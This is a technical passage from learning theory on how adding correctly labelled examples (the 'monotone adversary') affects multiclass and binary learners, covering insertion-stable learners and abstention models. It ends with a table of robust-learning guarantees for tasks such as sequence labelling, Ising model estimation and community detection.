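On clean data, a class with many labels is learnable exactly when its Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz dimension is finite, a 2022 result that Hanneke, Moran and Zhang describe. This dimension plays the role that the VC dimension plays for two labels. For some multiclass and partial classes, the only known learners use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which loses its guarantee against the monotone adversary. In January 2026, Larsen and colleagues therefore asked whether any learner for these classes can still achieve error that goes to zero against this adversary.

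Nobody seems to have answered this question in general, but some cases are easy. With finitely many possible inputs, the learner can memorise the labels, since all are correct. If the adversary's additions are at most a fixed share of the data, Blanc and Valiant's subsampling method can replace the dependence on the number of inputs with one on its logarithm. After subsampling, the data behave like independent draws from a mixture of clean and added examples, and a learner that does well on the mixture also does well on its clean part. This argument does not extend to infinitely many inputs.

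The corresponding question for two labels was settled in August 2026. As Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports, Mehrotra proved that for every VC dimension d of at least 2, the best worst-case error is of order

d log(n/d) / n.

ERM achieves this rate, so no learner can remove its logarithmic factor for every class. In Mehrotra's proof for d = 2, the adversary adds correctly labelled examples until two rules that disagree on an input with probability of order (log n)/n would have produced exactly the same training set. If the adversary can add only a constant number of examples, a learner can still achieve an error of order d/n.

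Johny found that the additions never increase a learner's error if the learner is insertion-stable, meaning that correctly labelled additions can only shrink the set of inputs on which it errs. For intervals, the learner that predicts the smallest interval containing all the positive examples has this property, and its expected error is at most 76/n, however many examples the adversary adds. Johny also compared two classes that both have VC dimension 2 and a best possible mistake bound of 2 in online learning. The monotone adversary raises the error rate by a factor of log n for only one of them, so these dimensions alone cannot determine how much the adversary raises the error. The size of the increase is unknown for linear classifiers.

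Johny's theorem is for two labels, but its argument works for any number. The learner for the censor's list is insertion-stable because a new example either reveals the list or changes nothing. The monotone adversary therefore cannot harm it, even though uniform convergence fails. It is not known whether every learnable class has an insertion-stable learner.

Another possible approach is to let the learner abstain. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), examples arrive one at a time, and the adversary inserts correctly labelled ones. All mistakes count against the learner, but abstentions count only on clean examples. If the adversary is oblivious, the paper gives matching upper and lower bounds for binary classes of finite VC dimension, though its algorithms for this case still assume that the clean examples are exchangeable.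 If the adversary is adaptive, the guarantees require either a known clean distribution or further conditions on the class.

In the table, η is the corrupted share of the unit in the second column. Constants are omitted except in the first three rows.

| Task | Unit of contamination | Best guarantee | Efficient algorithm? | Open point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting any structured output, bounded loss | whole example | excess risk 2η + 2Δ | not in general | best constant |
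| Labelling a sequence, loss is the share of wrong labels | one label | excess risk 2η + 2Δ | not in general | guarantees for rare labels |
| The same, with each prediction using w words | one word and its label | excess risk 2wη + 2Δ | not in general | links over long distances |
| Estimating a distribution with s outcomes | whole object | total variation error √(s/n) + η | yes, observed frequencies | using the links between parts |
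| Estimating an Ising model with weak links and no external field | whole object | total variation error η log(1/η) | yes | stronger links |
| Finding communities in a network | one node and all its edges | error exp(−C/k) + poly(k) · η | yes, if ρ²g is at least of order k² log k | removing the factor log k |
| Learning a binary class with VC dimension d ≥ 2 | added correct examples | error d log(n/d)/n | not in general | which classes avoid the logarithm |
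| Learning any learnable multiclass or partial class | added correct examples | none in general | none known | whether the error can go to zero |
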